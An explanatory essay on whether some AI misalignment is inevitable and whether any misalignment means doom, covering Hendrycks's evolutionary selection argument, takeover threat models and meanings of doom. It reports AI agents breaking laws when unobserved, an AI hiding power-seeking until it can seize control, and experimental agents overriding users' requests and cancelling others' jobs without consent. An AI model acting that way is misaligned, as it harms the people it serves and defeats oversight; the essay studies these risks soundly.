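# Is some AI misalignment inevitable, and does any misalignment mean doom?

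## The two claims and where they come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. An AI system is aligned with a person or group when its goals or behaviour match what they want, and misaligned when there is any mismatch. A customer-service chatbot that made up a refund policy to please a caller would be misaligned with the company that runs it, though the harm would be minor. Researchers worry more about future systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, because such a system might act on a mismatch in ways nobody could undo. The worst outcomes are called "doom", meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future.

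In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which applies evolutionary theory to AI, Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, holds that some misalignment is inevitable. He attributes to other people the view that any misalignment leads to doom.

### Selection outside biology

Hendrycks's argument that some misalignment is inevitable uses a general version of natural selection that doesn't require genes. Natural selection in this sense occurs in any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of successors. An AI system's fitness is how much people or other systems copy it, imitate it or continue it in the next generation. Selection pressure is how much having a trait changes the number of successors an individual leaves. For AI models, *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) defines selection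 pressure more concretely as how heavily a model's performance counts when developers decide whether to use it for the next generation, as a source of data or as a design.

Web browsers show how natural selection can work without biology. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator displayed static pages. Later ones competed on features, and Chrome drew users with its support for video, tabs, pop-up blocking and extensions. Internet Explorer had an enormous advantage because Microsoft made it necessary for certain websites and stopped users from removing it. But it kept falling behind the web's technology, and people left after repeatedly running into broken pages. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and turned to Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Chrome. Chrome was the fitter browser in the sense that its traits spread even to Microsoft's own browser.

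In that story, selection mostly served the users. Hendrycks worries that it may not always do so, because a product can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. He imagines some companies telling their AI agents "don't break the law" and others telling theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents under the looser rule have more options, so they tend to perform better. Competitors copy them, and lawbreaking AI can become common even if nobody wants it.

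### The contrast table

An appendix to the paper contains a table of twelve rows. The left column describes what Hendrycks calls the "Unreliable Training Causes Misalignment" view, and the right column describes his "Evolutionary" view. Both claims sit in a single row. On the left is "any amount of misalignment results in doom". On the right is "some amount of misalignment is inevitable", with the explanation that evolutionary forces act on humans and AIs incessantly. Several other rows help to explain why the two columns part ways here. In paraphrase:

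| | Unreliable-training view | Evolutionary view |
|---|---|---|
| What an advanced AI resembles | An optimiser that pushes one objective to the extreme | A form of life, selfish in its behaviour whether or not it means to be |
| How many AIs matter | One, in the top lab's server room | Many, acting in the world at once |
| How harm arrives | An AI gets loose and suddenly wipes humanity out | Humans lose ground until they are a second-class species |
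| What would help | A single airtight solution to alignment | A mix of social and technical measures that lower the risk |

It is natural to believe that any amount of misalignment means doom if only one AI matters and it pursues its objective without limit, because nothing would then check the effects of an error in that objective. If there are many AIs, an error puts an AI at a disadvantage. Hendrycks's example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that would take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that such an AI would not be very fit among rivals without the same senseless obsession. On this view, errors need not be fatal, but they never go away either, because the population of AIs keeps changing after its designers have finished with it.

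The claim that some misalignment is inevitable is easier to defend than it sounds, because "some" could be a small amount. In slides that present the same argument, Hendrycks (2024) calls misalignment inevitable "given natural selection" and describes the risk as a question of degree. If AI systems vary and inherit traits, some selection will occur, and it will probably move the population away from what people wanted, though how far is a separate question. Hendrycks also allows an exception to this inevitability in the 2023 paper, where he says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent competitive struggles and so thwart natural selection.

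### What follows if both claims are true

The table presents the two claims as rivals, yet they answer different questions and a person can believe both. Together they make a short argument:

1. If humanity builds advanced AI, some of it will be misaligned with what humans want, at least slightly.
2. If advanced AI is misaligned with what humans want, even slightly, doom follows.
3. Therefore, if humanity builds advanced AI, doom follows.

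The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The converse fails. A person can reject a premise and still think doom very likely, which is easier to see in probabilities. Write $M$ for "some advanced AI is misaligned". Then, supposing that humanity builds advanced AI,

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(M)\,P(\text{doom}\mid M) + P(\text{not }M)\,P(\text{doom}\mid \text{not }M).$$

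Taken literally, the two claims set both $P(M)$ and $P(\text{doom}\mid M)$ to 1. Hendrycks accepts that $P(M)$ is 1 but denies that $P(\text{doom}\mid M)$ is. However, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. If misalignment is certain, the term for doom without misalignment drops out of the sum, so $P(\text{doom}\mid M)$ must also be above 80%. Hendrycks therefore disagrees with the left-hand column much more about how doom would come than about whether to expect it.

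The argument is valid only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. But the first premise is most plausible when the word includes trivial mismatches, like the chatbot's refund policy, and the second when it covers only grave ones. Switching between these meanings can make the conclusion look far better supported than it is.

### Who says that any misalignment means doom?

The wording is Hendrycks's own. He calls the table's left-hand column "a cluster of AI-risk beliefs". Below the table, he cites earlier writers for the paperclip example and for the idea that a training flaw could make an AI value means as ends, but cites nobody for this row.

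Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the claim that any misalignment means doom, though readers who know the field will probably associate it with him. His "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) is among the best-known statements of pessimism about AI. His standard for success with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a human's) is "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Before the list starts, he writes that he is not asking for perfect goals, provable alignment or a match with exact human values, and that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. MIRI's edited version of the essay, *AGI Ruin*, keeps this passage.

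That is a surprisingly low bar, and it changes what his other sentences mean. Yudkowsky later writes that unaligned operation at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everybody on Earth. If "aligned" means "leaves survivors", that sentence is close to true by definition. But it makes the claim in the left-hand cell of Hendrycks's table if "unaligned" has its ordinary meaning of "not matching what people want". The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the summary may have arisen that way, though this is only a guess.

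Yudkowsky's later work with Nate Soares, also of MIRI, comes closer to the claim but doesn't make it. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no on the page "Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?", but add that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic. They explain why on a companion page, "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", with a thought experiment in which a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, shares every human value except the taste for novelty. It might make the world repeat the same "best" day for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that particular outcome, since engineers good enough to get so close would almost surely stop the AI before it escaped with its alignment unfinished. They believe that barely missing the target would probably be a catastrophe, but that hitting it is possible in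 principle.

Their view differs from Hendrycks's summary of the cluster in two ways. They say "likely" where he has "results in", and their claim concerns what a superintelligence ultimately wants, which leaves out many ordinary mismatches. The summary does have a basis. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a worry, dating from roughly the beginning of the field, that a safe AI's motives must be "exactly right". It rests on value fragility, the thesis that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth. Carlsmith notes that the 2025 book does not state the worry as explicitly. Hendrycks's summary seems to be a stronger version of this worry than its best-known defenders would endorse.

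Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to a literal endorsement. He writes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that when the stakes are existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

### Four positions

Yampolskiy also more or less accepts both claims, because he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case from a podcast interview as numbered premises: permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, which no complex software has managed; a system that rewrites itself can also store parts of its code elsewhere, which defeats any guarantee about its properties; and there is no second chance after an existential failure. The analogy with software seems to support only the claim that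 some misalignment is inevitable, since complex programs always contain bugs but nearly all of those bugs kill nobody. Even for that claim, the argument gets from "nobody can guarantee alignment" to "misalignment will occur" only by assuming that the system runs for a very long time.

Proponents of *Substrate Needs Convergence* accept both claims on evolutionary grounds. They hold that a self-sufficient ecosystem of machines would gradually evolve to expand until the Earth could no longer support biological life, and that the only safe course is never to build one. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the theory in nine steps. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can foresee every effect of repairing and upgrading itself. Some unforeseen changes will favour growth over the original goals, and selection will spread them. Preventing this would take more control than any system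 can have, so even an AI that began perfectly aligned with human wishes would drift away from them. In this theory a small misalignment is fatal because it grows, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it is fatal because a superintelligence gets exactly what it wants, and what it wants is slightly wrong.

The argument depends mostly on the step about control, which the post argues is plausible but does not prove. One commenter replied that some small error is nearly inevitable but that errors need not compound, since flawed humans run many systems with very low failure rates. This position accepts that misalignment is inevitable but denies that doom is certain. Hendrycks shares it, though he is far less optimistic. Carlsmith's view is similar. He thinks AIs built with current techniques will quite plausibly have strange, alien motives, and he grants that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong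 long-term goals would ruin the future. He proposes building AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, because such systems can have flawed motives and still behave safely. He still calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs of this sort "extremely dangerous".

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the opposite combination, in which misalignment is avoidable but usually fatal. Yudkowsky writes in "AGI Ruin" that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) lends some support to the claim that misalignment is usually fatal. In its toy models, catastrophe remains possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees, though this is much weaker than showing that misalignment results in catastrophe. If "inevitable" means "inevitable with today's methods,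 in today's hurry", however, Yudkowsky and Soares accept both premises, and the title of their book is nearly the argument's conclusion.

Rejecting both claims is the most hopeful of the four positions, and few people hold it without qualification. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose come near it in "AI is easy to control". A critical reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they estimate a 1% risk of human extinction from AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich find Hendrycks's argument "not compelling as it stands" because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. A plain-language post of the same name grants that AI systems vary, form lines of descent and face a market that weeds out failures, but disputes Hendrycks's inference that the survivors will be selfish. This objection removes one reason to believe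 that some misalignment is inevitable, but it doesn't address whether misalignment would be deadly.

Some recent work goes further and suggests that evolution could produce aligned AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that artificial agents might come to share human values much as humans acquired a moral sense, provided that they live in a society where cooperation continues to benefit everyone. Cowen complained in 2023 that Hendrycks made a string of verbal arguments instead of offering a formal model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) contains such a model. In it, selection favours full alignment when people direct their rewards at aligned AIs and the rewards make up for the replication those AIs lose by being aligned. Selection favours no alignment when people do not discriminate between aligned and misaligned AIs, and it can settle on partial alignment in between.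 If the model is even roughly right, "inevitable" is too strong a word, and much depends on whether people would keep up the rewards.

### The questions that decide the dispute

Choosing among the four positions means answering a series of questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. What counts as misalignment, and what counts as doom? Yudkowsky's bar and the everyday meaning of "aligned" are so far apart that the same sentence can be a truism or a wild claim.
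2. Do AI systems undergo natural selection, or do their makers choose so much that the term hardly applies?
3. If selection does act on AI systems, does it favour misaligned ones?
4. What happens when experimenters let AI agents compete and watch which ones spread?
5. Does a small error in an AI's values turn into a large loss when a powerful system acts on it?
6. Could a slightly misaligned AI destroy humanity, and would it have reason to?
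7. How much misalignment could humans live with in the long run?

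## What counts as misalignment and what counts as doom

### With whom, in what and when

A chatbot that makes up a refund policy is misaligned with the company that runs it, but the customer who gets the money may have no complaint. So a claim that an AI is misaligned is incomplete unless it specifies whom the AI is misaligned with, such as the developer, the user or humanity as a whole. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, suggest that the right party depends on what the AI can affect. A personal assistant that can affect only its owner may reasonably follow its owner's preferences, but a system that can shape humanity's whole future shouldn't follow one person's whims. For cases in between, such as an AI acting for a company, they suggest combining the stakeholders' preferences.

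An AI aligned with those people could be aligned with what they want now, what they would want if they knew all the facts, or the result of a vote. Dale and Saad also consider moral standards that don't depend on preferences, since some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor. An AI could match one of these targets perfectly and miss the others. Because people disagree, no AI can match what everybody wants, so some misalignment is inevitable in that sense. This conclusion doesn't depend on evolution, and it doesn't imply danger.

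An AI can behave as its developer wants without having the goal its developer intended. For example, an AI that wants only high ratings from its developer will behave well as long as good work earns high ratings. Conversely, an AI with the right goal might misread a medical record and hurt someone. Developers can observe behaviour but have to infer goals, so good behaviour is only partial evidence of good goals.

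Whether an AI counts as misaligned also depends on when it is judged. It may do what people want in every test and then fail in a situation the tests never covered. It may also suit its users when it is released but not ten years later.

In Hendrycks's contrast table, the claim that misalignment is inevitable requires only that an AI be misaligned with someone at some time. The claim that misalignment means doom is plausible only if the AI's goals are misaligned with humanity's and it is already powerful enough to act on them.

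### Four measures of size

Both claims are about amounts of misalignment, but Hendrycks doesn't name a unit. Once the other party is clear, there are at least four candidates:

1. The share of AIs that are misaligned.
2. The share of actions that go against what the party wants, out of all the actions that AIs take.
3. The distance between the AI's values and the party's. One simple version takes many pairs of possible outcomes and counts the fraction that the two would rank in opposite orders.
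4. The harm, which is how much worse things go for the party than they would have gone with aligned AIs.

The share of AIs that are misaligned can be very different from the share of their actions that are bad. If a developer runs a million copies of one model, each making a thousand decisions a day, and a flaw spoils one decision in 100,000, then every copy is misaligned but only 0.001% of their actions are bad. That is still 10,000 bad decisions a day, which would be an accounting problem if they were about refunds and a disaster if they were about drug doses.

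An AI that wants power could behave impeccably until it can seize it. Until then it takes no bad actions and does no harm, although its values were far from human ones all along. An AI that wants only high ratings might have values just as far from ours and never hurt anybody. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the taste for novelty, and causes an enormous loss even though its values are close to human ones.

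Two groups with the same share of each kind of action can get very different results. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services and could complete at most eight requests. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received its own. The set of numbers was the same in both conditions, and with two of the models the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate. But groups with different numbers did markedly better, presumably because agents with the same number tended to crowd into the same choice.

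Inferring one measure from another therefore needs its own argument. Natural selection mainly affects the shares of different kinds of AI, because it makes some more common than others. Value fragility is about the distance between AI values and human values, and doom is a kind of harm. Svarc makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment* against philosophers who argue that AI goals will conflict with human ones. Nation states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict with people. Svarc thinks these facts alone give little reason to expect states to destroy humanity, and asks for a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction. How large a share of AIs would have to be aligned for humans to survive is a separate question.

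### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

The best-known example of misalignment comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on their genes through their own children and their relatives'. It did so by giving them hunger, a sex drive and other urges that used to have that effect. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* includes a passage in which Soares points out that early apes couldn't reason about their genes. When their descendants became able to, they still didn't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar from AI. He thinks its good behaviour will turn out to be shallow just as its abilities leap forward.

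Jacob Cannell, who wrote the post, thinks the example shows the reverse. There are about eight billion people, and he says that if a typical species of great ape scores 1 for success, humans score more than 10,000. He accuses Soares of criticising a detail of the design and ignoring the result. He also argues that if intelligence often made species lose interest in reproducing, we should find traces of others that became clever and then died out, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants, and he knows of none. Cannell concedes that people could only find themselves in a lineage that survived, but they might still have found the remains of others.

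The main reply in the comments is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. The commenter imagines a gene A, whose carriers have slightly more children than other members of the species, though each copy of A slightly lowers everyone's fertility. Gene B does the opposite. A spreads until every member carries it and B disappears, even if the species then dies out. If $n$ is the number of copies of a gene and $N$ is the number of copies of all the versions that compete with it, Cannell measures success by $n$ and the commenter by $n/N$. Growth to eight billion people raises $n$ but need not raise $n/N$. By the commenter's standard, people who could have more children and knowingly don't are failing.

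Another commenter objects that a gene could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect score by that standard if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell argues that selection acts on whole organisms and species as well as on genes, and builds defences against genes that spread at the expense of the group. The critic replies that treating whatever a search process produced as its target makes misalignment impossible by definition. This seems the most damaging objection to Cannell's position, though it doesn't settle what the target is. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* proposes treating relative fitness as a target specifically in sexual species, which would make it less universal than the critic assumes.

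The two sides talk past each other because the four measures give different results. If being aligned with evolution means wanting to spread one's genes, nearly all humans are misaligned, although Cannell thinks some people do consciously pursue this. The share of misaligned actions is much lower, since eating, keeping warm and looking after children still help spread people's genes. The distance between wanting pleasure and wanting copies of one's DNA is large. The harm is zero if measured by the number of people, but severe if measured by the relative frequency of a childless person's genes.

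The verdict could also change over time. One commenter put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, just above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, with many rich countries already below that. Another replied that the people with the most control over how many children they have are choosing to have fewer.

Cannell's case for optimism also depends on many humans having roughly comparable power. He has granted that the analogy to human evolution breaks down if one AI suddenly takes over the world, which he compares to a single medieval person doing so by magic. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that the world after such a medieval takeover would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and called that a high probability of doom. Human evolution can't show whether AI will lead to many agents with comparable power or to one that takes over.

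### When people change and the AI doesn't

Misalignment is a mismatch between an AI's values and human values, so it can grow when human values change, even if the AI stays the same. An AI aligned with the typical voter of 1850 and unchanged since would oppose votes for women today. Hendrycks's claim that evolutionary forces act incessantly on humans and AIs covers such changes in human values as well as changes in AIs.

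Genetic selection changes human values, but slowly. Commenters on Cannell's post expect people who want more children to become more common over a few generations, and one suspects that selection among cultures now matters more than selection among genes. Developers replace AI models far more quickly than genes change human values, so a model is unlikely to be in use long enough for genetic change to matter. Culture changes values quickly enough to matter, and an AI that kept running institutions for decades could fall badly behind.

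People's values can also change in response to arguments. Dale and Saad examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection produced some human values without regard to whether they were right. They adapt a thought experiment about someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it. Philosophers have used such arguments against the taste for retribution and the habit of favouring one's own species. If people came to accept one of these arguments, an AI that kept their old values would be misaligned with them. An AI would also be misaligned if it accepted the argument and people didn't.

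A developer could try to keep up with changes in what people want by retraining the AI, or by having it follow their current wishes. But an AI that can persuade people can also close the gap between its goals and theirs by changing what they want. Many people would still regard that as a failure of alignment, even though no gap remained.

### Agents that serve their own users

A group can also suffer when each AI works for somebody. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people send their own agents to draw on one shared resource. They tested five AI models on 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups sharing a food order or a booking. The experimenters compared teams, in which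 each agent served one person, with a single coordinator that served everyone. In some teams, the agents could message one another.

The coordinator generally did better, by a wide margin in the budget setting. In one scenario there, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of work (tokens are the chunks of text that models produce) from a budget of 100 million, so some work had to take priority. Across all the budget scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a coordinator achieved 64%. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. The gap was much narrower in the code queue, with 81% for teams and 92% for a coordinator. At the clinic, teams did much worse than a coordinator when patients' details arrived over several calls, but for some models the gap nearly vanished when each patient explained everything at once.

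Agents often did too little. As budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Messages also went unread. In the shared orders and bookings, one user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases.

These are mostly failures of coordination, and not all of them should count as misaligned goals, but the agents were also partly to blame. In the shared orders and bookings, agents overrode somebody's request in 65–77% of team episodes, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half, according to an AI judge that the experimenters didn't check against human judgement. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times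 per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet the group usually scored higher in episodes with such interference, so the same action was misaligned with the person whose job was cut and served everyone else.

Modest fixes recovered much of the loss. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and follow through raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In the budget setting, a team leader told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The harm was far from inevitable in these settings, but these fixes require someone with authority over every agent. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may not have such a person.

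Agents can fail in similar ways when they merely react to the same news. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) put agents and people on the same routes and gave them a shared warning. Of the 240 people, 129 had average travel times under an hour, while no agent did. The researchers attribute this to the agents being too similar, though the design didn't isolate that cause. Shen, Zhu and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which agents that were each given alignment training can still complete unethical or illegal tasks as an organisation.

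### Meanings of doom

"Doom" is as ambiguous as "misaligned". Not every writer draws the line at extinction or a permanent loss of control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, as existential risks. They leave out a mere loss of political control to AIs that let people run their own lives. A fourth meaning is the loss of most of the value that the future could have had. The definitions agree when everyone dies, with a possible exception for value if the AIs that replaced humans had worthwhile lives. They disagree about almost everything else:

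| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential risk for Cappelen and colleagues? | Permanent loss of control? | Most value lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand people survive for millennia under AI rule | No | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| AIs govern for ever, but people run their own private lives | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| People stay in charge and settle for a mediocre future | No | No | No | Yes |

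The phrase "loss of control" is used especially inconsistently. It names the mildest outcome on the list in *AI Survival Stories*. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by their severity and by how hard they are to stop, and reserves "strict" loss of control for human extinction. It leaves out permanent disempowerment because that outcome is so uncertain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an endpoint in its own right, in which people have no realistic way to regain their influence but could remain alive and even prosperous. A disaster from which humanity recovers isn't doom on any of these definitions, however many people it kills.

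A claim can therefore be right about one kind of doom and wrong about another. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but probably not all of them. If that is right, a misaligned takeover would mean doom in the sense of a permanent loss of control, but probably not in the sense of extinction. Hendrycks's fear that humans will become a second-class species is also primarily about control, so he doesn't need to show that humans would be wiped out.

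Probabilities change even more when doom means the loss of most of the future's value. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that his views are close to these: a better than 80% chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, but an expected future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one if it does. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of the best feasible value. Let $X$ be the value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best feasible one, and suppose that no such future is worse than worthless. Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives

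$$P(X \ge 0.5) \le \frac{E[X]}{0.5} < \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.2.$$

Fewer than one in five surviving futures would be mostly great. On these numbers, the chance of doom is below 20% if doom means a near-total loss of value, and above 80% if it means missing more than half of the possible value. The looser meaning makes it much easier to defend the claim that misalignment results in doom, but also the claim that doom follows even if every AI is aligned.

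This makes published estimates of the probability of doom, or p(doom), hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, and warns that the people listed use different definitions and often give no time frame. Its figure for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is 46%, his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, which is the figure Longterm Wiki gives for him, and the chance that most humans die within those ten years at 20%.

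Surveys have the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey question that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Someone who expects humans to survive as the powerless wards of AIs could give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die.

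## Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

Hendrycks believes that some misalignment is inevitable because evolutionary forces act constantly on humans and AIs. This argument fails if AI systems don't evolve by natural selection, though misalignment could still be inevitable for other reasons. AI systems fairly easily meet biologists' short test for natural selection, and most of the dispute is about how much follows from that.

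### Lewontin's conditions

The test comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection acts on a population if three conditions hold:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones from which they derive.
3. Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection referred to bodies and behaviour. His 1985 version dropped that reference, as Boudry and Friederich note, and its three conditions are abstract enough to cover ideas or software.

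An equation by the geneticist George Price shows how the conditions work together. Let $z_i$ be the amount of some trait in individual $i$, $w_i$ its number of successors, and $\Delta z_i$ the average difference between its successors' trait and its own. With bars for population averages, the average trait changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[w_i\,\Delta z_i]}{\bar w}.$$

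The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of imperfect copying. Suppose that half of 100 AI agents give brief answers. Customers like brevity, so each brief agent has three successors and each long-winded one has one. The brief agents leave 150 successors and the others leave 50, which raises the share of brief agents from 50% to 75%. If a tenth of the brief agents' successors turned out long-winded, the second term would be −0.075 and the share would reach only 67.5%. The first term would be zero if all the agents were alike or if brevity didn't affect sales.

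Hendrycks also gives a stricter version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, for populations with separate generations. Individuals must vary in the trait, and the trait must covary with how much information they pass on to later individuals, partly because it causes them to pass on more. The variation must also persist without "developmental bias", which roughly means that the process of making successors must not push the trait in one direction.

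The causal requirement excludes traits that spread without causing the spread. A model that overuses semicolons might spread because its maker has the biggest sales force, but that wouldn't be selection for semicolons. The requirement about bias excludes changes introduced by training, which matter more for AI. If human raters reward flattery during training, each new model could flatter more than the last even if every model were equally popular. The population would move away from what people want without selection, and the remedy would be to change the raters, not the market.

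### Hendrycks's case that AIs qualify

Natural selection requires variation, which a single all-powerful AI would not provide, so Hendrycks argues that there will be many AIs. He expects them to become competent gradually and at different tasks, as they have so far. Several AIs can work in parallel, and users want different things from them, such as defensive systems for an army, profits for a company or a personalized assistant for a private person. He adds that varied groups of models make better predictions than single models, and that variety protects a population as mixed seed protects a field from disease.

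The comparison with seed is weak because a farmer plants mixed seed to guard against their own losses, whereas nobody owns the whole AI population or chooses its mix. Many AI products also run on the same few underlying models, which reduces the variation among them. Still, Hendrycks's argument requires only modest variation, and two rival model families are enough for selection to begin.

He counts any process in which earlier AIs shape later ones as retention. Developers adapt old models into new ones, and AIs can imitate other AIs or generate training data for their successors. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. Rapid progress is also compatible with retention, because each version may resemble the one just before it even if this year's model barely resembles one from three years ago.

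Differential fitness is the easiest condition to meet, since people use, copy and imitate some AIs more than others. An AI might spread because it is useful, because it only seems useful, or because it is awkward to switch off. The condition is met whichever of these traits spreads most.

Hendrycks expects AI evolution to be fast because its speed depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years, and AIs could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But selection can't work faster than the results can be evaluated. An automatic test can rank new versions of a program in minutes, whereas customers may take months to try a product, notice its faults and switch. Evolution should therefore be fastest where automatic tests do the selecting, and it should favour whatever those tests measure.

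Lewontin's test is easy to pass. In an appendix, Hendrycks lists ten kinds of things that evolve in this sense, including languages, legal systems, musical genres and car designs. He doesn't claim that they are all dangerous, since car designs aren't agents and political parties can't exist without people. Passing the test doesn't show that AIs will turn against people.

### Is the copying good enough?

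Yudkowsky was sceptical of such claims long before Hendrycks's paper. Perry Metzger had predicted that selection pressure will exist wherever several actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky responded by asking how much pressure there would be. According to a summary of the post, selection has large cumulative effects only if traits and fitness vary substantially and stay strongly correlated for many generations, traits are inherited with high fidelity, new variation keeps arising, and births are frequent. Corporations compete and sometimes die, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations.

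Hendrycks answers that retention requires only similarity between one generation and the next. Ideas evolve even though people don't copy them exactly, and the Price equation works for any degree of resemblance.

How good the copying must be depends on how strong the selection is. Suppose that a trait multiplies an AI's number of successors by $1+s$ compared with its rivals, and that each successor fails to inherit the trait with probability $u$. Ignoring successors that acquire it by accident, a rare trait spreads only if

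$$(1+s)(1-u) > 1, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad u < \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

A trait with a 3% advantage spreads only if fewer than about 3% of successors lose it, while a trait that doubles an AI's popularity spreads even if nearly half lose it. Some AI products are many times more popular than others, so inaccurate copying needn't stop a trait from spreading once it exists.

Sloppy copying makes it hard for selection to build anything intricate. If a strategy needs 100 separate features, and a successor has a 1% chance of losing each one, only 37% of successors inherit the whole strategy. With 1,000 features, only 0.004% do. Sloppy copying could therefore spread a simple tendency, such as a willingness to break the law if nobody will notice, but could hardly build an elaborate plot from nothing. Hendrycks's argument depends mostly on simple tendencies, so Yudkowsky's objection weakens it less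 than it first seems to.

A copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is normally exact, so selection has no variation to act on. New models trained from scratch do vary, but they inherit their predecessors' traits only loosely. Organisms copy their DNA faithfully but with small errors. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in organisms such as animals and plants of at most one in ten billion per DNA base pair copied, and complain that Hendrycks doesn't say where the mutations in AI would come from. Software agents that rewrite their own code may come closer to the biological pattern, since a computer can copy them exactly and then change one piece at a time.

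### Breeding AIs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that we can infer from this what the AIs will be like. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with design, and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations in one region are textbook cases of natural selection, while others are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves but have no source of variation.

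AI systems differ from textbook cases of natural selection. Companies borrow from their competitors, so their systems' lines of descent merge instead of branching like a tree. Engineers replace whole designs at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Most importantly, people choose which changes to try and which results to keep. Choosing which results to keep matters more, because it would determine what spreads even if the changes were random.

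The argument about borrowing seems to me the weakest of these, because a trait that competitors can copy may spread faster than the products it first appeared in, as Chrome's technology did when Microsoft adopted it.

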